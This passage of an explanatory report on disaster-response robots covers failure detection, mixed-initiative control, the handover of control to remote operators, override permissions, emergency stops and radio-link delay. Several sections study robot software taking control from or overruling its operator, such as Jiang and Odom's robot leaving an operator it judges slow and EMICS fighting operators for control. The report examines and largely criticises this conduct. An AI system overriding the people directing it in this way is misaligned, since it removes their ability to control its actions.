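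The rule requires a good estimate of the chance of failure, which can be low even when an accurate detector raises an alarm. Suppose that 1 action in 200 fails, and that a detector catches 95% of these failures but also raises a false alarm on 5% of the actions that would have succeeded. In 10,000 actions, the detector catches an average of 47.5 of the 50 failures and flags 497.5 of the 9,950 successful actions. Only about 9% of these 545 alarms correspond to real failures.

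Even if a detector caught every failure, with the same 5% false alarm rate, only 9% of its alarms would be real. Cutting that rate to 1% would raise the original detector's share of real alarms to 32%. The share also depends on how often actions fail. If 1 action in 20 failed, as might happen in rubble, half of the original detector's alarms would be real, provided that the false alarm rate stayed at 5%. The rate might rise, though, since almost everything in rubble looks unfamiliar.

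An alarm that is usually false can still be worth answering. At a 9% chance of failure, the rule favours a two-minute check if it would avoid a loss of more than about 23 minutes, or about 11.5 times the length of the check. This assumes that the operator takes every alarm equally seriously, which people tend to stop doing after enough false ones.

### Asking for help after a failure

Some systems request help only after a failure has happened. In *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures*, Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) describe one in which a large language model plans a robot's work one action at a time. The robot can drive somewhere, look for an object, pick it up, put it down or request help from an operator. After each action, the software reports success or failure, and the model chooses whether the robot tries again or requests help.

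A help request from the model describes the problem, and the operator drives the robot manually to fix it. The operator then types what they did, for example that the towel is now on top of the second robot, and the model uses this message to update its plan. Without the message, the robot might go back to look for the towel in its old location.

Hasegawa and colleagues tested the system in a space laid out like a home, where one robot with an arm and one that carried a box had 25 minutes to collect six pieces of rubbish. The robots made more progress when they could ask for help than when they worked alone. With help, they did almost as well on easy objects as when people operated them throughout, but they fell further behind on crumpled paper and empty bottles, which are harder to recognise or grip.

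Asking for help after a failure is reasonable when the failure is easy to undo, like dropping a snack cup. It would be a bad policy for a robot near the edge of a loading dock or one opening a valve beside explosive gas. In those cases the software has to call someone before it acts, so it needs some estimate of risk.

### Failures the robot does not detect

A system that asks for help after a failure must first detect the failure. Hasegawa and colleagues give the example of a robot that fails to grasp an object, which then falls off the table. If the software does not register the fall, the robot may keep searching the table for the object. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *Physical AI* that a closed gripper does not prove that the robot is holding anything.

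The tests that define success can also be too lenient. The rubbish-collection system counts driving to a place as a success if the software can plan a path there, so this check alone would not detect that the robot got stuck halfway. The system checks more carefully whether the robot has grasped an object, and uses another AI model to analyse a picture.

In the base-rate example, the detector misses only 2.5 failures in 10,000 actions, but the calculation assumes that every failure is equally likely to be missed. In practice, misses probably cluster, because the camera and software that caused an error are often the same ones that check for it. When the CLARKE program misclassified shadows as road damage, nothing triggered an alarm because the shadows met its criteria for damage.

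Measuring a robot's progress can catch some of these failures. If a robot keeps searching an empty table, a timer would eventually alert the operator. But a timer would not catch a search robot that drives past an unconscious person without recognising them, because the robot is still covering ground. Catching that error takes an independent source of information, such as a thermal camera checked against a video camera, or a person who reviews some of the pictures even when no alarm has sounded. A low number of calls for help is therefore weak evidence that a robot is reliable, since a robot with a poor detector will also rarely call.

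### Who may start the switch

Only the operator can switch between manual driving and autonomy under human-initiative control, only the software can under robot-initiative control, and either can at any time under mixed-initiative control. Letting the software switch by itself is useful when the operator is busy, out of contact or hurt, but the software may also take over from an operator who is doing something sensible.

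Chiou and colleagues compared these arrangements in two experiments inspired by disaster response. In the simulation, 16 people drove a robot through a maze-like arena and back. In one area, artificial noise in the laser scanner made autonomous navigation worse. In another, participants had to judge whether pairs of drawings showed the same object, which distracted them from driving.

The other experiment used a real robot on one floor of a university building. Twelve people searched three areas for victims and hazard signs, then marked their findings on a floor plan. A toy meerkat stood for a living victim and a teddy bear for a dead one. A box that was not on the robot's map narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces interfered with the laser, and one office had weak Wi-Fi. In the table, a higher workload score means participants found the run more demanding.

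| Experiment | Who could switch | Average time (seconds) | Workload score | Switches per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Operator only | 418.5 | 43.6 | 10.4 |
| Simulation | Software only | 392.3 | 28.9 | 3.1 |
| Simulation | Either | 374.2 | 33.2 | 13.6, of which 1.3 by software |
| Real building | Nobody (manual driving) | 366.3 | 38.9 | None |
| Real building | Operator only | 327.9 | 25.9 | 9.1 |
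| Real building | Either | 349.5 | 29.9 | 15.1, of which 3.4 by software |

In the simulation, runs were fastest when either side could switch, and slowest when only the operator could. But the operator-only runs came from a study the same people had done seven months earlier, so they may have improved with practice. The software also made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches per run, and none for four of the 16 people. So few switches seem unlikely to have saved 44 seconds, unless people worked faster because they knew the software would step in. One participant described feeling free to neglect the robot for this reason.

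The test in the building is better evidence, because Chiou and colleagues rotated the order of the conditions. Operators finished significantly faster when they could choose to switch to autonomy than when they had to drive throughout. Letting the software switch as well brought no clear benefit. The average time in that condition fell between the other two, and its difference from either could have been due to chance.

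Chiou and colleagues put this down to a conflict for control. An operator might drive up to a hazard sign to read it while EMICS was still measuring progress towards the middle of the room. EMICS would register a loss of progress and switch to autonomy, and the operator would switch back. Runs had six more switches when both EMICS and the operator could switch than when only the operator could, which is about what one would expect if operators reversed most of EMICS's 3.4 switches. Runs in which EMICS switched more often also took longer. This could be because EMICS interfered or because it stepped in more often for operators who were struggling.

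EMICS relied on information about what the operator was trying to do. Its rule about reversing covered one harmless reason for a lack of progress, but it had no rule for an operator stopping to look at something. This gap matters a lot in disaster work, because rescuers often want to stop and look at things that were not in the plan.

### Robots that take control from operators

The Idaho National Laboratory had the same conflict years earlier with a robot that had a built-in manoeuvre for freeing itself when stuck. In a preliminary experiment, the robot started the manoeuvre automatically, which confused some operators and led to what *Shared Understanding for Collaborative Control* (Bruemmer, Few and colleagues, 2005) calls a fight for control. The laboratory then changed the software so that the robot asked for permission first.

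Bruemmer and colleagues compared two ways of dividing the driving between person and robot. In one mode, the person drove and the robot intervened only to prevent collisions. In the other, the robot drove and gave way temporarily whenever the person moved the joystick. They gave 107 visitors to a science exhibition one minute each to find five objects, with no practice. Those who let the robot drive found 2.87 objects on average, compared with 2.35 for those who drove it themselves.

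A larger task gave a similar result. Twenty teams of six, mostly school pupils, had to find three mannequins in a maze. Each team divided up the driving, the navigation and the camera, so nobody had much to do at once. Teams finished in 467 seconds on average when the robot drove and 641 seconds when they drove. They also made fewer errors when the robot drove (16.8 against 25.1). But an error meant pushing the joystick in a direction the robot had blocked, and people push the joystick less when the robot drives.

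Almost all the participants were beginners, so the results may not hold for a trained robot crew. But they suggest a sensible default for beginners, in which the robot drives, the person can interrupt at any time, and the robot asks before doing anything surprising. *I call shotgun!*, an Idaho paper on a test with more than 100 novices, likewise reports the best results when operators focused on the search and gave the robot only occasional directions.

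In *Toward Initiative Decision-Making for Distributed Human-Robot Teams*, Jiang and Odom (2018) let a robot overrule its operator about where to search. Their software estimates how thoroughly the robot has searched the area around it and whether the operator is still searching there or moving on. At each step, the software either follows the operator's command or takes control. If the operator stays too long in one place, the robot can leave to explore somewhere new.

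The software was tested in 30 simulated runs, with simulated operators, in an area about 60 metres across with ten victims. The novice moved in random directions, the expert knew where every victim was, and the intermediate operator behaved like each of them half the time. Letting the robot take control improved the search for the novice and intermediate operators. It made no significant difference for the expert, whom the robot rarely interrupted.

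This shows that the software can distinguish a random search from a perfect one, which is an easy distinction. A simulated operator never has a good reason to linger and never takes back control out of annoyance. A real operator might stay beside a void after hearing faint tapping through the robot's microphone, and the software could not tell this from a beginner's hesitation. Jiang and Odom note that they did not study how taking control affects trust.

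Researchers also disagree about who should have the final say. In Jiang and Odom's account, Charles Billings, who wrote about aircraft automation, held that the human operator must always have final authority, while Neville Moray and colleagues argued that automation must have it when time is critical. Moray and colleagues' argument is strong for reflexes like those Murphy and Woods wanted, such as braking before a collision. It gives little support for overruling an operator about where to search, because that decision can usually wait a few seconds. The robot could instead suggest a new area and let the operator refuse.

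## How control is handed over and what the operator can override

After the software calls for help or the operator decides to step in, control must pass safely from the software to the operator. Murphy and Woods's third law requires a smooth transfer but leaves the details to designers. Murphy (2019), in *Telesystems*, argues that people will always want to be able to drive a robot by hand, if only to debug or retrieve it. But she warns designers not to rely on manual control as a "Plan B" unless they have explicitly designed the transfer.

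Murphy gives the example of DarkStar, an uncrewed aircraft that crashed. Its satellite link had a seven-second lag, and its screens were better suited to engineers diagnosing a fault afterwards than to a pilot trying to fly. She concludes that even experts could not have taken control in time.

### One handover, step by step

Suppose the robot in the smoke-filled warehouse is driving itself down an aisle when its laser scanner registers a sheet of plastic wrap hanging from a rack as a wall. The software can't find a way around it, so it alerts the operator.

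Before control changes hands, the robot should reach a safe state. On a clear concrete floor it only has to stop, but if its software sends movements in batches, it may carry out the rest of a batch after the decision to stop. *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that prevents this on robots that handle objects. A takeover signal has priority over the software's commands, and the robot's computer deletes any movements still waiting and goes into standby.

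The operator then needs an alert that is hard to miss. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) reports that US aviation rules require warnings to reach at least two senses, such as sight and hearing. The worst failure at this step is no alert. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), a review of research on driving, notes that when automation fails without an alert, drivers may react late or not realise that they need to act.

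The display should show what the robot was doing and why it stopped. In the warehouse, it could show the planned route, where the scanner detected a wall, and the camera's view of that spot. The operator could then see within seconds that the wall is plastic. If the screen shows only an error code, the operator may start looking for a fault in the motors.

The operator also has to rebuild situation awareness. Mutzenich (2022) points out in *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators* that remote operators often join with no prior knowledge of the situation and see it only through degraded video. The warehouse operator has to work out which way the robot is facing, how close its tracks are to the racks and whether the camera points straight ahead. If the camera is turned left, pushing the joystick forward will drive the robot towards something that isn't on the screen.

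The operator should then accept control explicitly, for example by pressing a button, and the display should confirm it. Otherwise, the operator and the software may both send commands. For example, the operator may steer towards the plastic while the route planner, which has just found another aisle, turns the robot around. Or the software may have released control while the operator thinks it is still looking for a route, leaving the robot stationary in the heat.

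In Zhai and colleagues' system, a robot leaves standby for human control only when the operator's commands are arriving. Touch can also show operators who is in control. In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), a study of people operating two robot arms, the handles gave a tactile cue when the software intervened. When several operators share the work, they also need to know which of them has accepted a call. In *Human-centered design and evaluation of a workplace for the remote assistance*, Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2024) built a workplace for people who assist automated road vehicles, with a screen that lists each request as waiting, in progress or completed.

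If the joystick is already pushed forward when the operator accepts control, the robot will lurch. In *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025), Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues avoid a similar problem on a robot arm that an operator moves with a stylus. The operator can engage the arm only when the stylus and the tool point the same way, and the controller ignores any command to move the arm too far from its current position.

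Once the robot is past the plastic, the operator returns control to the software. If the software's map still shows a wall there, the robot may not drive back the same way. For this reason, the operators in Hasegawa and colleagues' rubbish-collection test typed a message about what they had changed. The operator should also check that the robot has resumed its search, because it may still be waiting for someone to confirm the new route.

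### The time budget

If the robot keeps moving during the handover, every step uses up time. The handover is safe only if

detection + link delay + noticing + orientation + command + braking < time until the robot reaches the hazard

Suppose the robot is 5 metres from the open edge of a loading dock and moving towards it at 0.5 metres per second. It will reach the edge in 10 seconds. The times in the table are illustrative.

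| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Software detects the edge | 1.0 |
| Alert reaches the operator's screen | 0.5 |
| Operator notices the alert | 2.0 |
| Operator works out what is happening | 7.0 |
| Operator decides and gives a command | 1.5 |
| Command reaches the robot | 0.5 |
| Robot brakes | 0.5 |
| Total | 13.0 |

The robot must stop itself before handing over control, because the handover takes 13 seconds and a moving robot would go over the edge while the operator was still working out what the picture shows. The robot travels about 0.6 metres during detection and braking, and stops more than 4 metres from the edge. The operator can then take as long as necessary to look around.

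The handover would also finish in time if the robot drove at 0.38 metres per second or detected the edge from more than 6.5 metres away. But smoke might cut the scanner's range to 2 metres, which leaves only 4 seconds at the original speed. Both solutions also assume that the operator never takes longer than expected. An alert operator who needed 3 seconds for orientation instead of 7 would finish the handover in 9 seconds, before the robot reached the edge. A manufacturer could therefore demonstrate the handover successfully with an operator who expects it, even though it would fail with one who doesn't.

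Schrank and colleagues explain that German law requires an automated road vehicle to bring itself to a safe halt before a remote person intervenes, and that the intervention must not be time-critical. This is a good rule for a disaster robot wherever stopping is safe. Where it isn't, as beside a burning rack, the operator has limited time to respond even after the robot stops. The software therefore needs a fallback in case nobody answers, such as backing away to the last place where the temperature was acceptable.

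### How long people take to take over

Most measurements of takeover time come from drivers sitting in automated cars. Unlike remote operators, these drivers can see the road directly and feel the car move, which gives them an advantage, but their times still vary widely. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton at the University of Southampton found that drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when there was no emergency, according to Claims Journal's *Secondary Tasks Delay Takeover Time in Automated Vehicles* (2017). *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, a report for the UK government, gives a range of 3 to 20 seconds from studies of response times.

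The University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) recommends that designers plan for this range, not just the average. If the slowest operator needs 20 seconds just to get oriented, the handover at the loading dock takes 26 seconds, and the robot would have to detect the edge from 13 metres away.

A driver can take the controls before understanding the situation. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of the research, defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious input. A driver who turns the wheel after two seconds therefore has a takeover time of two seconds, even if they have not seen the lorry in the next lane. In an experiment described in the 2021 review of drivers' attention, drivers with 3 seconds to take over detected 29% of the hazards, and those with 6 seconds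 detected 49%.

In *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, Nick, Käppler and Deml measured how long remote operators take to help a road vehicle that has asked for assistance. Eighteen people watched recorded video of six situations, such as narrow streets and roadworks, and sent solutions on a touchscreen. From accepting the request to submitting the solution, they took an average of 28 seconds when they only had to classify an obstacle, 34 when they drew a path and 36 when they placed waypoints. These differences could have been due to chance.

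At 0.5 metres per second, a robot would travel between 14 and 18 metres in that time. Operators would probably take longer with an unfamiliar scene, because the participants saw the same six situations with each method and got faster with practice. The participants were also waiting for requests with nothing else to do. On the other hand, traffic scenes may contain more moving objects than an empty warehouse aisle.

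The operator in Pagliara and colleagues' bolting study was much faster, taking 3 to 10 seconds to get manual control of the arm. That was measured from when the operator stopped the arm to when the stylus was engaged, so it excludes the time needed to notice the fault. The same experienced person also did every trial. The figure is best understood as the time needed to use the controls, in addition to the time spent working out what has gone wrong.

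### What the operator sees

According to Murphy, a remote operator needs to know how the robot's parts are moving, what is around the robot, and where its body is in relation to those surroundings. A camera on the front of the robot mostly shows what is around it. The camera may show a gap between two racks without showing that the robot's raised arm is about to hit a shelf. Murphy compares operating a robot through a camera to looking through a keyhole.

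The supervisors in Jiang and colleagues' tunnel experiment had a display with four panels. The largest source of information was a three-dimensional map, which the robot updated as it explored, with its position and planned path marked. The other panels showed the camera pictures, the task list, and the state of the network connection and any errors. This is close to what an operator needs during a handover, because the map shows where the robot has been and the planned path shows what it was about to do.

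Adding more pictures can reduce situation awareness. When Mutzenich tested people's situation awareness with videos of driving, those who also had a rear-view picture did worse. In another of her experiments, people made faster and more accurate decisions about driving scenes when they watched 360-degree video in a headset than on a screen. During a trial of remotely operated warehouse vehicles, a pop-up message covered the picture from the camera on the forks.

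These results come from roads and warehouses, and a headset may suit an incident commander badly because it hides everyone else in the room. Still, the results suggest that the display should bring up the one or two views that explain why the robot stopped, and let the operator call up the rest. For the plastic sheet, those views are the forward camera and the map, with the map's supposed wall marked on the camera picture.

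### What the operator can command

The least demanding command is to approve or reject a plan. In one of Schrank and colleagues' test scenarios, a vehicle had stopped because of buildings reflected in a puddle. The remote operator only had to recognise the reflection and clear the vehicle to continue along its planned path. The warehouse operator could likewise approve a plan to drive slowly through the plastic sheet, if the software offered one.

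Asking an operator for approval works only if everyone knows what happens when the operator doesn't answer. *From Proposal to Execution* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) presents a mathematical model that distinguishes between software that advises a person, software that requests authorisation and software that acts on its own. The model also includes the person's available attention, and low attention can lead to a fallback action instead of the proposed one. For a disaster robot, the fallback should normally be to stay in a safe state. If the software treated silence as approval after 30 seconds, an operator on the phone to the incident commander could authorise a dangerous route without reading it.

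With a waypoint, the operator chooses a place and the software works out how to get there. This is useful when the software can drive but has chosen a bad route or can't find one. The operator must still judge whether the robot can physically reach the place. Participants in Nick and colleagues' study liked waypoints least, and they had a lower workload when classifying the obstacle than when setting waypoints or drawing a path. When the software has misclassified a harmless obstacle, correcting the classification may therefore be easier than setting a waypoint or drawing a path.

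Steering gives the operator control from moment to moment, and collision protection can remain on. Murphy calls this guarded motion, because the robot guards itself against unintended effects of the operator's commands. She lists five things that a designer has to decide, which the warehouse robot can illustrate:

- The monitored condition is what the software measures, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the robot's tilt.
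- The intervention criteria determine when it acts, for example when an obstacle is less than half a metre away.
- The command integration method determines what happens to the operator's command. The software might block it, reduce the speed or bend the path around the obstacle.
- The interface modality is how the operator learns about the intervention, such as a vibration in the joystick.
- Display preprocessing is what the software does to the information before showing it, such as colouring the obstacle red in the video.

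The last two are easy to neglect, but without them an operator can mistake a protected robot for a broken one. Not knowing why it won't move, the operator may keep pushing the joystick or switch the protection off.

At the lowest level, the operator moves each joint, track or flipper separately. This is slow and needs good video and a fast link, but it allows movements that nobody programmed, such as raising the robot on its flippers to reach a valve. The operator's work can be removed entirely only when the task is fully known in advance and nothing can change. *Design and Evaluation of a Touchscreen-Based Teleoperation Interface for Robotic Manipulators* (2026) tested three ways for people in Bristol to control an arm in Genoa: a joystick, a touchscreen and a single click that replayed a recorded movement. The study included the replay only as a benchmark for low mental effort, since it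 can't handle real decontamination work, which requires decisions along the way.

### The fallback ladder

Simple commands rely on more of the robot's software, so they stop working first when something fails. A fallback ladder is a series of ways to control the robot, each of which works without the component that has just failed. The table shows one for the warehouse robot.

| What the operator or crew does | What can have failed | What must still work |
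|---|---|---|
| Approves a route | Object recognition | Route planner, map, scanner, radio |
| Sets a waypoint a few metres away | Route planner | Position estimate, scanner, radio |
| Steers with collision protection | Map and position estimate | Scanner, live video, radio |
| Moves the tracks and flippers without protection | Scanner | Live video, motors, radio |
| Pulls the robot out with a rope | Radio, computer or motors | A clear path and someone within reach |

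The first four options all need the radio, and they share a battery and probably a main computer. A computer crash may therefore disable all four at once. The simplest way to check is to disable each component in turn during an exercise and see whether the operator can still bring the robot back.

Pagliara and colleagues tested part of such a ladder on a robot arm that tightens bolts on pipe joints, a common job in nuclear and scientific facilities. Normally, the arm moves to the bolt by itself, and a motorised tool tightens the bolt. An operator checks the result after each step and can repeat the step or take over. If a fault occurs, the supervising software brings the arm to a safe state before switching to manual control.

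If a tool broke, the plan was for the operator to use the arm as a wrench. Positioning a tool on a bolt takes only five of the arm's six independent movements, so the operator could turn the bolt with the sixth. The operator used the stylus to move the arm and feel the forces, and watched the torque readings on a screen. The arm's joints could not turn far enough to tighten the bolt in one go, so the operator had to turn it partway, let go, take hold again and repeat.

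This worked in 19 of 20 trials. In the other, the arm collided with itself, which the operator did not foresee although the display showed the arm's full posture. With only 20 trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 75% to almost 100%, even if each trial was an independent test. All the trials used one type of bolt, a fast wired connection and the same trained operator, who knew that the tool would fail.

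The study is nevertheless a good example of a designed Plan B. The researchers chose a failure in advance, found a method that did not need the failed part and measured whether a person could carry it out. They contrast this with an automated bolting system from earlier research, which could detect five kinds of failure and called a person for four of them. Its designers had not specified an interface for that person to use.

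In another test, the researchers compared a stiff arm with one whose controller let it give way slightly on contact. Each arm pushed its tool against a misaligned bolt 20 times. The stiff arm had to be reset by hand every time because it triggered a safety stop. The compliant arm never triggered one, and its average peak force was 50 newtons, compared with 163 for the stiff arm. A good low-level controller can therefore prevent some takeovers, and it still protects the equipment when a person is in control.

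Manual recovery can be slow even when it succeeds. Pagliara and colleagues cite a study of operators running bolts by remote control at the Joint European Torus, a nuclear fusion experiment. The median time per bolt was between 163 and 240 seconds, depending on the operator's experience. About 30% of the total time went on work outside the normal procedure, and individual delays lasted from 12 seconds to more than 10 minutes, mostly because of small misalignments. A fire service that plans to finish a task under manual control should allow enough battery for the extra time.

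### When the operator may lift a protection

The warehouse operator can see that the wall is plastic, but the robot's collision protection still stops the robot. If the operator can't override that protection, the robot is stuck behind something it could easily push aside. Murphy and Woods accepted that designers may withhold an override when events move too fast for people. Here the robot is standing still, and the operator has better information than the scanner provides.

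It is reasonable to allow an override when the operator has time to think and can see something that the protective software has misread. The consequences of a mistake also matter. If there is a steel shelf behind the plastic, a robot moving at walking pace or slower will probably get a dent. If there is an unconscious person behind it, the robot could injure them, so the operator should check with the thermal camera first.

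An override should lift as little protection as possible and expire by itself. The operator could switch off the obstacle stop in one direction, at very low speed, for the next metre, while the protections against tipping and falling off edges remain on. Murphy observed that operators turn off the autonomy they have, which suggests that if a single switch controlled all the protections, they would soon be off most of the time. An operator who turned them all off to get past the plastic would forget to turn them back on and reach the loading dock without any.

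An operator may sometimes want to accept a real risk to the robot. A strict tilt limit would have blocked the flipper manoeuvre that the team at the German chemical plant tried in rehearsal. That team had time to build a safer tool, but if a trapped person were running out of air, losing the robot might be acceptable.

Under Murphy and Woods's second law, a robot responds to people according to their roles, which implies that not everyone with a tablet should be able to override its protections. The operator in control can reasonably lift a protection that guards only the robot. If the robot might injure someone or block an escape route, the incident commander should decide, because the operator may not know who else is in the building. Permanent changes, such as a higher tilt limit for every mission, should be left to the engineers who can test them.

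Written requirements do not fully determine whether the operator or the robot has final authority. One requirement that Mavridou and colleagues collected lets the operator override the automation and take partial or full manual control. Another lets the operator change the system's configuration only within its safety and performance limits. Some of the five experts they interviewed also thought that a robot must sometimes temporarily overrule a person, especially when there is an error or little time. A buyer should therefore ask for a list of the protections, showing who may lift each one and which ones nobody can lift during a mission.

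### Emergency stops and software stops

Everyone working with the robot should be able to stop it, including people who aren't allowed to override anything. A stop button works only if the parts it depends on work. With a software stop, the operator's computer sends a message to the robot's computer, which then commands the motors to stop. If either computer has frozen, the stop fails. The supervisors in Jiang and colleagues' experiment had an emergency stop on the same screen as the map and the task list. This is convenient, but it would be little use in a real mission if the screen stopped responding.

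An independent emergency stop bypasses the main computer. A separate button signals a separate receiver on the robot, which cuts power to the motors whatever the software is doing. A remote stop relies on radio, so it needs its own channel. A firefighter whose sleeve is caught in a track can press a button on the robot, but an operator 200 metres away cannot reach it.

Cutting the power is not always safe. A tracked robot will stay still on a level floor but may slide on a staircase unless its brakes engage automatically when the power goes off. A robot arm without brakes may drop what it is holding, and a drone will fall. For some robots it is better to brake to a stop before cutting the power. The cameras, lights and speaker should stay on in either case, so that the operator can see what happened and talk to anyone nearby.

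Releasing the stop button should not set the robot moving again. A standard in Mavridou and colleagues' collection requires a deliberate restart from outside the area that people and robots share. In a factory, the person at the restart switch can usually see whether anyone is still inside the fence. The remote operator of a disaster robot may have only a forward camera, so before restarting the robot, they should get confirmation from the crew on site that nobody is touching it.

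### Handovers in written requirements

A handover that is missing from the requirements may not get designed or tested. Mavridou and colleagues gathered 361 requirements for human-robot teams from 14 standards, technical reports and research papers and sorted them into 21 types. Several of the requirements concern handovers. For example, the robot must notify the operator when a safety-critical operation changes mode and show whether the person or the system is expected to perform a task. If the robot exceeds its safety threshold, it must either protect itself or ask the operator to take control safely.

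One US Federal Aviation Administration requirement is that early warnings of a failure should take into account how long the user needs to adjust. Mavridou and colleagues also argue that specifications should settle who stabilises the system after a failure, who diagnoses the problem and who decides what to do next. In their analysis, the robot usually detects the failure, the person usually chooses the response, and the two carry it out together.

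The researchers then tried their categories on another 448 requirements from 19 sources. Only one dealt with recovery from a failure, three with starting or restarting the system, and four with overriding it or shutting it down. Mavridou and colleagues consider this a real gap in how engineers specify such teams. The gap may be narrower in formal standards, since the original 361 requirements, which came more from such standards, included 11 on recovery, four on restarting, and 11 on overrides and shutdown.

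For emergency and first response, the second collection contained 61 requirements from four sources. None covered failure recovery, restarting, overrides or notifying the operator of a change of mode. Seven dealt with safe states and protective actions, and four with who is responsible for what. Four sources can't represent the whole field, and fire services may have better requirements in purchase contracts that researchers have not seen. A service writing such a contract could start by requiring a robot on a loading dock to stop at least a metre from an edge without human help, alert the operator within a second, show the reason for the stop, and stay still until the operator accepts control.

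## What happens when the radio link is slow or lost

An operator can accept control only if the robot's request gets through. Nearly every form of remote takeover, from approving a route to moving a single flipper, depends on the same radio link, which disasters tend to damage or fill with other people's traffic.

### Why disasters break the link

Radio signals weaken with distance and lose more strength in concrete, earth and wet rubble. Steel reflects them, so a robot behind a row of metal racks may lose contact with an operator only 30 metres away. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, heavy radiation shielding and power cuts disrupted communications, which Robohub describes as the biggest problem for the robots sent inside. Nuclear plants are an extreme case, but ordinary buildings also disrupt radio links. In a Department of Homeland Security announcement republished by Newsroom America,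 Byung Hee Kim, a manager at the department, said that tactical teams might need to work deep inside buildings where radio coverage is unreliable.

A power cut can shut down phone masts and the operator's own equipment. *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments* (2021) describes a brief power cut during the Subterranean Challenge, when one operator lost contact with most of the robots and lost half of the base station's display. The robots and their radio relays kept working because they ran on batteries. Power cuts can also trigger requests for help from many robots at once, as happened with robotaxis in San Francisco in December 2025.

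Even a working network may be too crowded. After Hurricane Ian in 2022, the volume of detailed pictures from drone teams overwhelmed the phone and satellite links, and data managers had to carry hard drives to emergency centres. At the CURSE'26 exercise the networks were intact, but Manzini and colleagues estimate that each map still took about an hour to upload. The CLARKE program then labelled the damage in only 3.5 minutes on average. The researchers recommend running CLARKE on a computer with the drone team to avoid the upload, but the person who checks the labels may still be at the other end of the link.

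### Delay, limited bandwidth and total loss

Latency is the delay between an event at the robot and its appearance on the operator's screen, or between a command and its effect. A delayed picture can be sharp but out of date, so the operator turns the robot, sees nothing happen, turns it further and overshoots.

Bandwidth is the amount of data the link can carry each second. When it is low, the robot has to send fewer or less detailed pictures. Steering commands need very little bandwidth, so an operator may still be able to move a robot whose surroundings they can hardly see. They may also be unable to tell whether a blurred shape is a coat or a person.

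When the radio link is lost completely, the operator loses both video and control, and can't tell whether the robot has stopped, fallen over or kept driving. A frozen picture can be more misleading than a blank screen because it looks like live video from a robot that is standing still. The display should show how old the latest picture is.

These problems often occur together. A weak signal loses packets of data, and sending them again uses up bandwidth and adds delay.

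### How far a robot travels before it stops

The distance a robot covers before a remote command stops it is

stopping distance = speed × total delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

The total delay runs from when a hazard enters the camera's view to when the brakes begin to act. It includes the time for the picture to reach the operator, the operator's reaction time and the time for the command to reach the robot. If the operator reacts in 1 second, the total delay is 1.2 seconds on a link that takes 0.1 seconds each way, and 3 seconds on one that takes 1 second each way. The speeds and decelerations in the table are illustrative.

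| Robot | Stopping distance with a 1.2-second delay | Stopping distance with a 3-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked robot at 0.5 metres per second, slowing by 1 metre per second each second | 0.7 metres | 1.6 metres |
| Drone at 8 metres per second, slowing by 4 metres per second each second | 17.6 metres | 32 metres |

Braking accounts for only 0.125 metres of the tracked robot's stopping distance, so better brakes would hardly shorten it. The drone needs 8 metres to brake even with a perfect link and an instant reaction. Both examples assume that the operator is already watching for hazards. An operator who has to be called to the screen needs much longer to react, as in the handover at the loading dock.

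The formula can also set a speed limit. If smoke cuts the camera's view to 2 metres, the tracked robot must be able to stop within that distance, which limits it to 1.1 metres per second with the shorter delay and 0.6 with the longer one. Software can measure the link delay and enforce the limit, which is safer than expecting the operator to notice that the link has slowed.

### How operators adapt to delay

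When the delay is long, people usually make a short move, wait for the picture to catch up and then move again, rather than steering continuously. William Ferrell, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described this move-and-wait habit in 1965, after experiments in which people operated a simple remote manipulator with delays of up to about three seconds. They could still do precise work, but it took longer.

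The time lost to delay grows with the number of moves. If it takes 20 moves to get around a fallen pallet, a round-trip delay of 0.2 seconds adds 4 seconds of waiting, and a delay of 2 seconds adds 40. An operator who can set a waypoint on the far side of the pallet waits only once or twice.

Short delays may make no practical difference. In *Intuitive HRI Approach with Reliable and Resilient Wireless Communication for Rescue Robots*, Edlinger, Anschober and colleagues tested a tracked robot on a course of four traffic cones set 1 metre apart. The operator saw only the video. In separate three-minute runs, a device on the link added 100 milliseconds of delay, dropped 10% of the data packets, limited the link to 10 megabits per second, or did all three. The robot completed 12 to 13 rounds in every run, including one with no interference.

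This result is reassuring about a slightly poor link, but the test was mild. The robot never needed more than 8.5 megabits per second, so the bandwidth limit had no effect. A robot moving at 0.5 metres per second travels only 5 centimetres in 100 milliseconds. Each setting also had just one run. The result provides little evidence about delays of a second or more.

A faster link would not remove all the waiting, because operators also need time to look and plan. *Deploying the NASA Valkyrie Humanoid for IED Response* (2019) describes a humanoid robot rehearsing tasks for dealing with improvised bombs. Even at best, the robot stood still for half of the task time waiting for its operators, a total of 13 minutes and 14 seconds.

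### The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals

The DARPA Robotics Challenge was the largest public test of human-robot teams on a bad link. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, set it up after the Fukushima accident. In the June 2015 Finals, 23 teams each had an hour to guide a robot through eight tasks: driving a vehicle, getting out of it, going through a door, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall, completing a surprise task, crossing rubble and climbing stairs. *Why So Many Robots Struggled with the DARPA Challenge* (Crowe, 2015) reports that only three teams completed all eight.

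DARPA deliberately degraded communications at its robotics finals. Each team had two links to its robot. One carried only 9,600 bits per second but stayed on throughout, according to Boston Engineering (2022), which led an independent study of the event. The other carried 300 megabits per second, about 31,000 times as much. IWL's *Degrading the Network at the DARPA Robotics Finals* explains that the fast link had no planned interruptions during the driving, vehicle exit, door and stairs tasks. During the indoor tasks, it cut out for around 30 seconds at a time, on a schedule the teams did not know.

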